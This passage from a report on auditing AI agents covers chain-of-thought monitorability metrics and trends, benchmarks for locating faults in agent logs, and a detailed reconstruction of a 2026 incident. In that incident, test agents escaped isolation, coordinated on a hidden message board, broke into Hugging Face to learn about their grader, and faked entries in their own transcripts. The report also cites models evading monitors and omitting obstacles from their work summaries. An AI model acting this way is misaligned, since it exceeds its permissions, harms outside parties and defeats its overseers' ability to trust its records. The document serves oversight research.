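or 18 refunds. It would be unfair to expect the monitor to find the note's influence in all 24. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) therefore divides the monitor's detection rate by *R* and caps the result at 1. If the monitor detects the influence in 12 of the 24 refunds, its sensitivity is 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67. The full score also penalises false alarms. According to *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), it combines the sensitivity with the geometric mean of two true negative rates. If that mean were 0.9, the product would be 0.6.

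Chance can badly distort these scores. With only 30 runs of each kind, a note that has no effect will often seem to have a small one. OpenAI originally kept every case with an apparent positive effect, and in one test the score seemed to fall late in a model's training. Guan and colleagues found that the fall was mostly noise. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether an influence is real and the other 40% to calculate the score. Under the new method, there were too few valid cases from late in that training to report a score.

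A monitor may also do well because it can predict the agent's action from the task alone. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines the *uplift* from reasoning as the monitor's performance with the prompt and the reasoning, minus its performance with the prompt alone. If almost every refund above the limit ended in a split payment, a monitor could predict the split from the amount, so its accuracy would not be evidence that B's reasoning was informative.

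### How length and training change the scores

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has some of the most detailed results for a recent model. It compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on three kinds of task. The monitor had to detect a planted influence, identify the steps that a problem required, or predict a property of the output, such as whether the agent had cheated on a coding task.

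| What the monitor saw besides the inputs | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning; the gap narrows as reasoning gets longer |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Reasoning and actions | Lower at most lengths |

For both models, monitors generally did better when the reasoning was longer, and much better with reasoning than with actions alone. Most of Astra's decline came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty. In two tests, however, Astra scored lower than Sol even when their reasoning was the same length. The planted influence changed Astra's answers, but the reason Astra stated seemed unrelated to it, much like B's sentence about instalments. The better results for actions alone are partly misleading, because OpenAI found that some came from the monitor misjudging Sol.

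Astra also needs to write out less of its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without written steps. In results OpenAI published, Astra solved problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. In December, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reported newer AISI estimates of about 40 minutes for Astra and at most 6 for earlier models. Choosing between one payment and two takes far less thought than that, so such an agent could make most of the decisions in a refund without writing down a reason.

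*Controllability* is a model's ability to follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as an instruction to write it only in lowercase. In texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. The Astra and Sol results undercut the reassurance OpenAI had offered about six months earlier, in a March 2026 post called *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Recent models also sometimes succeed in evading monitors when testers instruct them to. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at this than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

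According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, and some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, can increase controllability, as can training on text that other models wrote. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

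The study relies on two indirect measures, controllability and how well a model performs without written reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability with monitorability in 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the instruction and the test. Инк, a Russian business magazine, reports that in some of OpenAI's tests the more controllable models were no better at evading monitors. Astra's lower g-mean² is therefore stronger evidence of a decline in monitorability than its higher controllability.

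The decline may not be inevitable. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* presents monitorability as a side benefit of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. It improved monitorability in three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less monitorable. These were test models made for research, so the method has not yet been shown to work on a system like Astra.

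Инк reports an earlier OpenAI finding that a fairly small model with long reasoning can sometimes match a stronger model with short reasoning. The small model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power, which a company that handles millions of requests may not want to pay for.

OpenAI's Astra uses a "looped" architecture, which passes information through the same layers of the network several times before it produces the next piece of text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about competitors extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

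### What developers disclose and what outsiders can read

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists Astra's lower monitorability among the seven most important facts about the launch, and says the results show a need for audits that look beyond written reasoning. OpenAI has promised to publish monitorability results for future frontier reasoning models as long as this kind of monitoring remains important to its safety strategy, and has added them to reports on several older models. Its later report on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which thezvi quotes, also found that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work. That result should concern a deployer that reads only an agent's closing summary more than controllability does.

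AISI's own tests support the same conclusion. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing unflattering numbers, but outsiders can check only some of them because the company controls access to the raw reasoning. Apollo tested Astra before its release but had to compare it with GPT-5.5 because Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning. Developers often give outsiders a summary instead of the raw reasoning, as they do for several agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues. A summary can omit a sentence an examiner needs, and a good score for raw reasoning doesn't show that the summary is equally informative.

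When AISI tested Astra on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the summaries of its reasoning were missing. AISI could generally understand the raw text, though it was compressed and had more unclear phrases than that of earlier models. Early evidence also suggested that Astra's reasoning may become less legible in later turns of a long task.

Seeing an agent's full reasoning doesn't guarantee a better check either. In a simulation reported by Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the records containing a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's report doesn't give the number of records or explain the result. A plausible rationale may have misled the monitor, and AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. For a time, OpenAI asked AISI to process the raw reasoning only with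 OpenAI's own models. AISI said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

### Whether reasoning should count toward a transparency score

The case for counting stated reasoning as evidence is that the text already exists, costs little to store and often helps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends investing in monitoring this reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warns that such monitoring is imperfect and may be fragile. Some questions are very hard to answer without stated reasoning. For example, OpenAI points out that an agent that does badly on purpose can look exactly like one that lacks the ability. Investigators of the 2026 agent incidents also used written reasoning.

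An agent's stated reasoning may omit the real reason it acted. A common reply is that a model has to write down its reasoning for difficult tasks, so the most dangerous plans would still be visible. OpenAI's tests of Astra give this some support, since Astra couldn't hide its working on maths problems that it needed to reason through. But *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* reports failures in such cases, so the reply can't be relied on as a general rule.

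Scoring stated reasoning could also make it worse evidence of why an agent acted. If an index gave points for reasoning that mentions the company's rules, developers could train agents to mention the rules whether or not the agents follow them. OpenAI tries to avoid strong training pressure on the text of the reasoning because of a similar concern. Bakker and Anwar's method doesn't train against a monitor, so it is less risky than rewarding text that a monitor rates highly.

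A sensible index would give no points for the mere presence of reasoning. It would report measured monitorability separately from the quality of the action log, and say whether outsiders get the raw text, a summary or nothing. Monitorability should be measured at the settings customers use. At medium reasoning effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower in almost every test. Comparing texts of equal length would partly hide that difference. Even at customers' settings, test results may not carry over to ordinary work. In another OpenAI study that Exame describes, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions that OpenAI analysed.

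In a single dispute, reasoning is most useful as a lead. If B had written that it was splitting the payment to avoid the limit, the examiner would have good reason to investigate, but not yet proof. OpenAI's monitor, for example, wrongly flagged some of Sol's coding runs because the reasoning described forbidden shortcuts that Sol had tried and then undone. An innocent explanation is even weaker evidence and can't replace a missing field in the log. If B wrote that the supervisor had approved 900 euros, the examiner would still need the approval record.

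## How well people and models find faults in agent records

Even with a complete, protected log of the refund and the agents' raw reasoning, the examiner has to find what went wrong. A conventional program often stops with an error message at the point of failure, but an agent can fail silently and continue. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later. Researchers have measured how well people and language models find these faults, mostly by giving them records of failed runs and asking which agent and which step caused the failure.

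### What counts as finding the fault

*Agent-level accuracy* is the share of failed runs for which a reader names the responsible agent, and *step-level accuracy* is the share for which the reader names the exact step where the mistake occurred. Human experts agree on the correct labels, so they need a rule for choosing which mistake to label when a run contains several.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, use a counterfactual rule. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run τ, replace one mistaken action with a correct one, and let the later steps follow from it. If the new run is τ′, the mistake is *decisive* when

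Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If several mistakes are decisive, the earliest one gets the label.

In the earlier example, agent A handed over a figure of 900 euros although the company owed only 450. Suppose agent B was meant to check that figure against the original payment but didn't. Under the counterfactual rule the fault is A's, because handing over the right figure would have prevented the overpayment. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. B could still have caught A's error, so under their rule the fault is B's. Both rules are reasonable, but an examiner who assigns responsibility has to say which one she used.

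Experts also disagree when they apply the same rule. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two examiners each flag 10 of 100 refund runs and agree about 90 of the runs. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 82, so κ is only (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44.

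*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean kappa of 0.89 for three annotators who labelled the same 30 runs. Chen and colleagues used a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. Before their experts discussed their differences, alpha was 0.72 for the agent at fault and 0.64 for the step. The three experts who labelled runs for Zhang and colleagues were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

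In some runs, more than one step can defensibly be named as the fault. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.1's answer differed from the experts' label, it often named a later step in the same chain of errors. A strict accuracy score gives no credit for that answer, although an examiner who started from the later step might well trace the errors back to the one the experts labelled.

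Speed matters too. Nian and colleagues define *Audit Detection Latency* for a broken rule π as

ADL(π) = *t*(detect) − *t*(violate),

where *t*(violate) is the time of the first action that breaks the rule and *t*(detect) is the earliest time at which the record is sufficient to determine the violation. If B makes an unauthorised payment at 14:00 and the software writes the day's entries at midnight, the latency is ten hours. It is still ten hours if nobody opens the log for a month, so a company should report separately how long its reviewers take. An average latency also means little without an estimate of how many violations the record never reveals.

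### Naming the agent and naming the step

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They had GPT-4o look for the mistake in each log by reading it all at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the mistake. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures from three systems and kept each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. To find the faults, they mainly used an agent that could search the record, and a second version could also replay a run from a suspected step.

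Barke and colleagues used software to help GPT-5 find the faults in 170 failed runs. The software first writes rules based on the tool descriptions, any company policy and the run so far. For example, if a tool returns a list of T-shirts, the number of options the agent reports must match the list. The software then checks each step against the rules and passes any violations to GPT-5, which decides where the run went wrong. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 126 of the runs that Zhang and colleagues had labelled.

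| Test | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, whole log at once | 184 | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, one step at a time | 184 | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, full record | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full record and replay | 220 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Barke and colleagues, customer service | 39 | 66.7% | 42.7% |
| Barke and colleagues, web and file tasks | 44 | 71.2% | 36.4% |
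| Barke and colleagues, cloud incidents | 42 | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 126 | Not scored | 45.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | 126 | Not scored | 45.2% to 50.0% |

Zhang and colleagues' figures are averages across two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the task supplied. The 53.5% for naming the agent and the 14.2% for naming the step come from different methods, although the abstract attributes both to "the best method". Reading the whole log was the most accurate method for naming the agent, but it was worse than guessing for naming the step.

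Newer models are clearly better at finding faults. On the same kind of run, GPT-4o found the labelled step in about 13% of cases when it read the whole log, compared with 45% to 50% for GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. But these runs have at most ten steps, no more than the refund run. In the 2025 tests on runs of 93 to 130 steps, all three reading methods scored close to zero.

For cloud incidents, the rule checks raised GPT-5's accuracy in finding the right step only from 80.2% to 82.5%. Half of those runs have three steps or fewer, so the high score is less impressive. The checks helped much more with customer service, where they raised accuracy from 29.9% to 42.7%. Barke and colleagues tried several settings, and the table gives the best result for each kind of run, which probably overstates the method's accuracy a little.

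The rule checks can also mislead. In one run, an agent treated a PDF as downloaded when it was not, and based the rest of its plan on that error. Much later, a guardrail blocked a request. Because the block was a real event and easy to find, the software identified it as the cause of the failure and missed the earlier error. Someone examining the refund could make the same mistake by focusing on the blocked payment when the wrong figure came from the hand-over.

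Identifying the agent at fault is easier than identifying the faulty step, partly because a run has fewer agents than steps. An examiner who knows that B handles payments can often guess that a payment error was B's, but to find the step she also needs to know what inputs B had each time it acted. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs from the record, accuracy fell from 66% to 56% for the agent and from 30% to 19% for the step. Naming the agent may be enough for a company that wants to know which agent to repair, but an auditor deciding whether B broke a rule needs to know the step, because B's lookup, its blocked attempt and its two payments fall under different rules.

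### Before, during and after a run

Zhao and colleagues also tested what an auditor can catch at different times. They used different data and questions for each stage, so the scores don't directly show how much each extra piece of evidence helps.

Before a run, the auditor has only the configuration. In the refund case, she might notice that agent A can call the payment tool although its job is to deal with customers. The test covers 1,187 configurations, and the task is to flag permissions that go beyond what the agent's task needs. The score, F1, combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of excess permissions found. Flagging every permission scores 0.601, a set of simple text rules scores 0.654, and a language model scores 0.695.

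Such a test can easily go wrong. One of the six sources of configurations always put the permission that the task needed at the top of the list. A rule that kept the first permission and flagged the rest therefore found all 510 excess permissions with no false alarms, without using any information about what the permissions allowed.

During a run, the auditor sees a growing part of the trace and has to predict whether the run will fail. The score is the probability that a failed run gets a higher risk rating than a successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. On 376 coding runs, a method that uses the links between steps reached 0.742 after a quarter of the run. A method that used only the amount of activity reached 0.794, mainly because failed runs in that collection tend to be shorter. On 660 customer-service runs, no method reached 0.7 at any point, even with the complete trace. Live monitoring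 would be harder, because nobody knows during a run when a quarter of it is over.

These tests concern task failure, which is difficult to predict, but many violations can be detected without prediction. If the software has the approved sum, it can check each payment against that sum and stop B before the money leaves.

After a run, an auditor can look for the step that was at fault, but can't prevent an action the agent has already taken, such as a payment. A company should therefore check permissions beforehand, block forbidden actions and read logs afterwards, because each catches things that the others can't.

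### Partial records and unsupported claims

Examiners often see only part of a record. Chen and colleagues found that in at least 21% of the 184 failures from the 2025 study, developers can't reliably identify the fault from the agents' outputs alone. A partial record is more dangerous when it looks complete, because the examiner doesn't know to ask for what is missing.

Tallam (2026), in *Partial Evidence Bench*, tests whether a model notices. Each of the 72 tasks has six invented documents, and in 58 tasks a document that matters lies outside the model's permissions. In one task, the model has to say whether a business transaction should go ahead. The visible documents support proceeding with caution, but a hidden annex reveals an uninsured liability that should stop the deal. The main measure is the *unsafe completeness rate*:

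unsafe completeness rate = (incomplete tasks answered as if complete, with no correct report of the gap) / (all incomplete tasks)

A simple program that ignores missing documents scores 1, the worst result. In exploratory tests on 21 incomplete tasks, GPT-4o scored 0.048, failing one task, and Claude Opus scored 0. Tallam reports a high rate for the smaller Claude Haiku. The good results are encouraging, but in the worked example one of the visible documents mentions that restricted material exists. The refund log gave the examiner no such hint that a blocked payment was missing.

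An agent's claims about a record may be unsupported even when the record is complete. *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes the institute's project in which language models check the citations in an agent's report. Each check, or "probe", applies a fixed set of criteria and records a verdict with reasons in a machine-readable audit trail.

Suppose A's email tells the customer that he will get his money within five days and cites the refund rules. The probes would ask three things:

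- *Faithfulness:* do the rules say five days?
- *Completeness:* do they add something the email leaves out, such as a longer period for bank transfers?
- *Sufficiency:* are the rules strong enough evidence for the claim, or does the promise depend on the customer's bank?

The probes can run while the agent works or afterwards. They compare claims with documents that people have selected, so a claim that repeats an error in those documents would pass. A claim could also pass all three checks even if the agent never used the source. NIST presents the project as early research and reports no error rates.

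Benchmarks tend to cover one part of the path from evidence to action. Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that tests the full provenance chain, including sources, tool calls, memory and messages between agents. They applied a fixed rule to their ratings and published the steps, but no second person rated the benchmarks independently, and the catalogue isn't exhaustive. If they are right, a reader that scores well on every existing test could still fail to connect a false note in an agent's memory with a payment made a month later.

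### Language models as graders

Experts took 20 to 40 minutes to read one trace in these studies, so developers have a strong reason to use language models as graders. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 148 traces in which experts had marked 841 errors. The models had to locate and classify every error. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 18.3% on research tasks and 5% on coding tasks for getting both location and type right. The coding traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight models couldn't accept input that long.

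The models also gave each trace an overall score. The correlation with the experts' scores, where 1 is perfect, ranged from −0.27 to 0.82 depending on the model and type of task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores for research tasks followed the experts' fairly closely, at 0.74, but its accuracy in locating the errors was only 20%. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern. All three of their methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in one system, despite making many mistakes about single runs. A grader can therefore be useful for comparing versions of an agent but poor evidence in a dispute over one refund. These models are old, and the more recent results on short runs suggest that current ones would do better.

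A grader built on the same model as the agent may also repeat the agent's mistakes. If B misread the refund rules, the grader may misread them in the same way and approve the payment. The main test by Zhang and colleagues had this weakness, because GPT-4o graded many runs by agents that also used GPT-4o. Other models showed much the same pattern, but the test wasn't designed to measure the effect of sharing a model.

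The answer key can also cause this problem. In Zhao and colleagues' test of permissions, two models labeled 661 configurations, and a permission counted as excessive only if both agreed. Either model would therefore have found every permission labeled excessive if it had taken the test. The researchers scored a third model to avoid this, but they caution that models from different companies may still share preferences.

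Companies rarely make clear whether their graders are independent. Of the 63 public documents Shi and DiFranzo examined, only four made this clear, while 37 clearly described traces.

### How many runs to read

Readers in the fault-location tests have an advantage over an auditor because they know that every run failed. An auditor first has to find the runs that contain a violation, and some of those look like successes, as B's split payment did because the customer got his money.

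Suppose 1 run in 1,000 contains a violation and the examiner reads 500 runs at random. If she never misses a violation that she reads, the probability that she finds at least one is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

If she misses half of them, the probability falls to 0.22. To have a 95% chance of finding one, even a perfect reader would need to read 2,995 runs. The experts in the study by Barke and colleagues averaged 22 minutes per run, and at that rate the reading would take about 1,100 hours.

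A language model costs far less. Barke and colleagues paid about 5 cents per run for GPT-5 alone and 18 cents with a cheaper version of their rule checks. At those prices, having a model read 100,000 runs would cost between $5,000 and $18,000. But most of its flags could be false alarms. Suppose the model catches 90 of the 100 violations in those runs and wrongly flags 5% of the other runs. It would flag 4,995 harmless runs, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be real. Checking every flag by hand would take longer than reading the random sample of 2,995 runs.

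The examiner can save much more time by choosing which runs to read. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 runs include a blocked payment, and 80 of the 100 violations are among them. If she reads 74 runs at random from that group, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. She should still read some of the other runs, because otherwise she will find only the kind of violation she expected. She can select the runs with blocked payments only if the log records them, which the original refund log did not.

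## What investigators could reconstruct from the 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, in which each agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a target program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. Some of them began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service, and between 11 and 13 July hundreds of them worked together against Hugging Face. Impossible tasks seem to have contributed to this behavior. According to OpenAI, no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the shared service were among those 198.

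OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gave an outside account the same day. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both organisations have put the report on their websites, but the two copies describe the same investigation, so neither independently confirms the other.

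### The records and the terms of access

OpenAI supplied nearly all the evidence. The outside investigators could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy OpenAI made of the message board on 20 July. The copy had 1.2 million entries, which the investigators pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and its raw reasoning.

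OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice. They spent six days on its premises between 29 July and 16 August and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They couldn't query the research model that drove most of the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. Fortune (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July, the dates of almost all the transcripts. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, its own investigation, or the origins of the behaviour in training. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and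 colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

Wijk and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The first figure is easier to trust, because a plain text search for the board's name found it in 1,196 transcripts. The second comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the transcripts and labelled what each agent did. They give no error rate for those labels.

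### How complete the transcripts were

The investigators could check the transcripts against a second record, the message board. If the board contains a message that no transcript shows an agent posting, the transcripts are incomplete.

Investigators first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack, and could identify the author for only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

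For the last visit, OpenAI provided the 1,196 transcripts from the text search. The investigators could now match 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that posted them, and six more to a likely agent or its script. With the extra transcripts, they also discovered for the first time that agents had successfully faked some entries in their own transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their collection produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts capture a little over 90% of it. The transcripts capture less because some end early and others lost entries when an agent's environment reset. The sample is a little small for the first claim, because even 99 matches out of 100 are compatible with a true share just under 95% at the usual 95% confidence level.

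This test comes close to measuring the Action Coverage Rate for one type of action, posting a message. Hugging Face would care much more about coverage of the actions that reached its private data. Nobody can calculate that from the published reports, because neither compares the transcripts with Hugging Face's logs action by action.

Record Fidelity is also only partly known. The transcripts lacked a timestamp for each action, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the timestamps with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from clock readings that agents happened to come across. In about 139,000 checks, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. Stretches with many clock readings were overrepresented in the checks, so errors elsewhere are probably larger.

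Decidability, phase coverage and Gap Burden can't be calculated, because OpenAI hasn't published a list of rules or phases to measure against. It is still easy to tell whether agents followed some individual rules. For example, agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw, and the transcripts show many of them pursuing other routes.

### Who acted, and on whose instructions

The agents chose their own names on the board, and any agent could use another's name. One agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another, and at least 19 agents then adopted cryptographic signatures. The names were therefore declared records, but the investigators could check them by tracing messages back to transcripts, and they found that a name usually belonged to one agent throughout.

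They could also trace instructions from one agent to another. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, which the recipients often divided and passed on. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The graph of influences that Nian and colleagues suggest would describe this better than a single chain, but neither report provides such a graph for the whole attack, so Attribution Completeness remains unknown.

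The reports contain much less information about human decisions. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff linked suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After a further compromise and some repairs, OpenAI approved new runs, which began on 7 July. From the reports, an examiner can trace much of the attack back through the agents to the test, but can't tell who made the decisions to keep testing or what they knew at the time. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its response to such incidents.

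Even connecting the attack to OpenAI required records from both companies. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison's favourite detail, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), is that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials.

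### Transcripts that the agents altered

Many agents believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they tried to make their work look legitimate. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain faked tool calls. In one, a command should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST".

All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Their search missed some cases they already knew about, so the true number is probably higher. They also can't rule out a few subtle fakes. They found no agent that had managed to delete or rewrite earlier entries.

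Tool results are instrumented records, not declared ones, but the agents that faked results changed them before the software recorded them, so hash chains and signatures would not have helped. Only a separate record of what the tool did, made where the agent could not alter it, could have exposed a careful fake.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but the investigators found fakes in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. These findings are hard to reconcile, though both could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from those transcripts. Neither OpenAI nor the investigators report whether they do, and checking OpenAI's report was outside the investigators' remit.

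A similar doubt applies to the message board, which OpenAI copied the day after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any important way, because they saw no successful attempt and little reason for agents to try, but they can't rule it out. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. Neither report mentions hashes or signatures on the transcripts or the copied board, so a reader can't assign an integrity level to either.

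### What the agents wanted

Hugging Face could examine what the agents did on its systems. Adrien Carreira, who works there, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was cautiously working out what it could do. The article says the agents were looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI likewise describes an attempt to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked.

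The investigators inferred why agents joined from the agents' stated reasoning. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to label the motives in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment, allowing several motives per agent. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it picked the grader for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail.

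The agents' behaviour supports the investigators' reading, because the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flags and would have had little use for a list of answers. But 89 of 100 agents were also interested in solutions or earlier attempts, so the two accounts differ less than they first appear to.

Agents that could produce the right flag kept hacking because of a false belief about the grader. Investigators could learn this only from the agents' reasoning, since no list of actions would have revealed it. The reasoning is also more credible than usual here, because the agents put great effort into faking their actions and seemingly none into faking their thoughts. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged at all, and future agents may assume that they are.

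The investigators' reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol was a bigger weakness. They used it to analyse the transcripts because many ran to millions of tokens, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It left a large amount of data out of one early graph, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and described an agent's deceptive change to Hugging Face's code too charitably. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice the model lying, but they aren't confident that they would have caught a lie.

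The investigators couldn't establish why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, so they don't know whether the agents would have managed to cheat. Their remit also excluded other questions, such as whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR had argued that an independent investigation should cover that question and the causes in training, and acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI studied the training and reported that cheating had increased during the runs that led to the main model, but this finding has not yet been independently verified.

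### How long detection and disclosure took

OpenAI's report and its presentation on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference, make it possible to date several related events. Numbers in brackets are days since the start of each event.

| Event | Start | When OpenAI noticed | When the public could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents leave messages for each other on a shared service | 12 May | About 26 May (14 days) | By 5 August (85 days) |
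| Agents gain administrator rights on that service | 26 June | Related alert on 27 June (1 day); takeover found on 5 July (9 days) | By 5 August (40 days) |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July (9 days) | 16 July, from Hugging Face (5 days); 21 July, from OpenAI (10 days) |
| Agents take over more of OpenAI's own infrastructure | 19 July | 19 July (same day) | By 5 August (17 days) |

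The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own infrastructure, so OpenAI discovered its part in the attack on Hugging Face partly by accident. The evidence had probably existed for more than a week, because the agents discussed the attack openly in their reasoning and on the board. Audit Detection Latency measures only the time until the record is sufficient to establish a violation, so it may have been close to zero even though people took nine days to look.

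Better logging alone wouldn't have solved this. An internal team saw agents using a message board in May, but OpenAI says its significance still wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the company accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but it improved its detection of this kind of behaviour after learning what to look for.

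The delays in the table may be shorter than usual. Hugging Face noticed the attack, shut the agents out and told the public within days, and a victim with weaker security might have done none of this. The table also omits incidents that nobody noticed or that a company kept to itself. The agents were taking a hacking test without OpenAI's usual safeguards, so the 7% of transcripts with faked entries can't be used to estimate how often a customer-service agent would fake one. Still, this one case establishes that agents can falsify their own transcripts and that a developer can hold the evidence of an attack without knowing it.

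Most of what the public knows also comes from the companies involved, whose statements can change. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that OpenAI later updated its public statement to mention the limited use of four accounts on outside services. He doesn't consider this a failure, as long as companies date their corrections and don't make them silently. Wijk and colleagues worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and they say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but they relied on OpenAI for every transcript they read.

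## What makes an evaluator credible

An outside evaluator who sees only what a company chooses to show her may be no more reliable than the company. OpenAI selected the first transcripts given to the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and that selection left out most of the relevant activity. OpenAI later gave them many more, but it could have refused.

### The argument for outside evaluation

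The usual argument has four premises:

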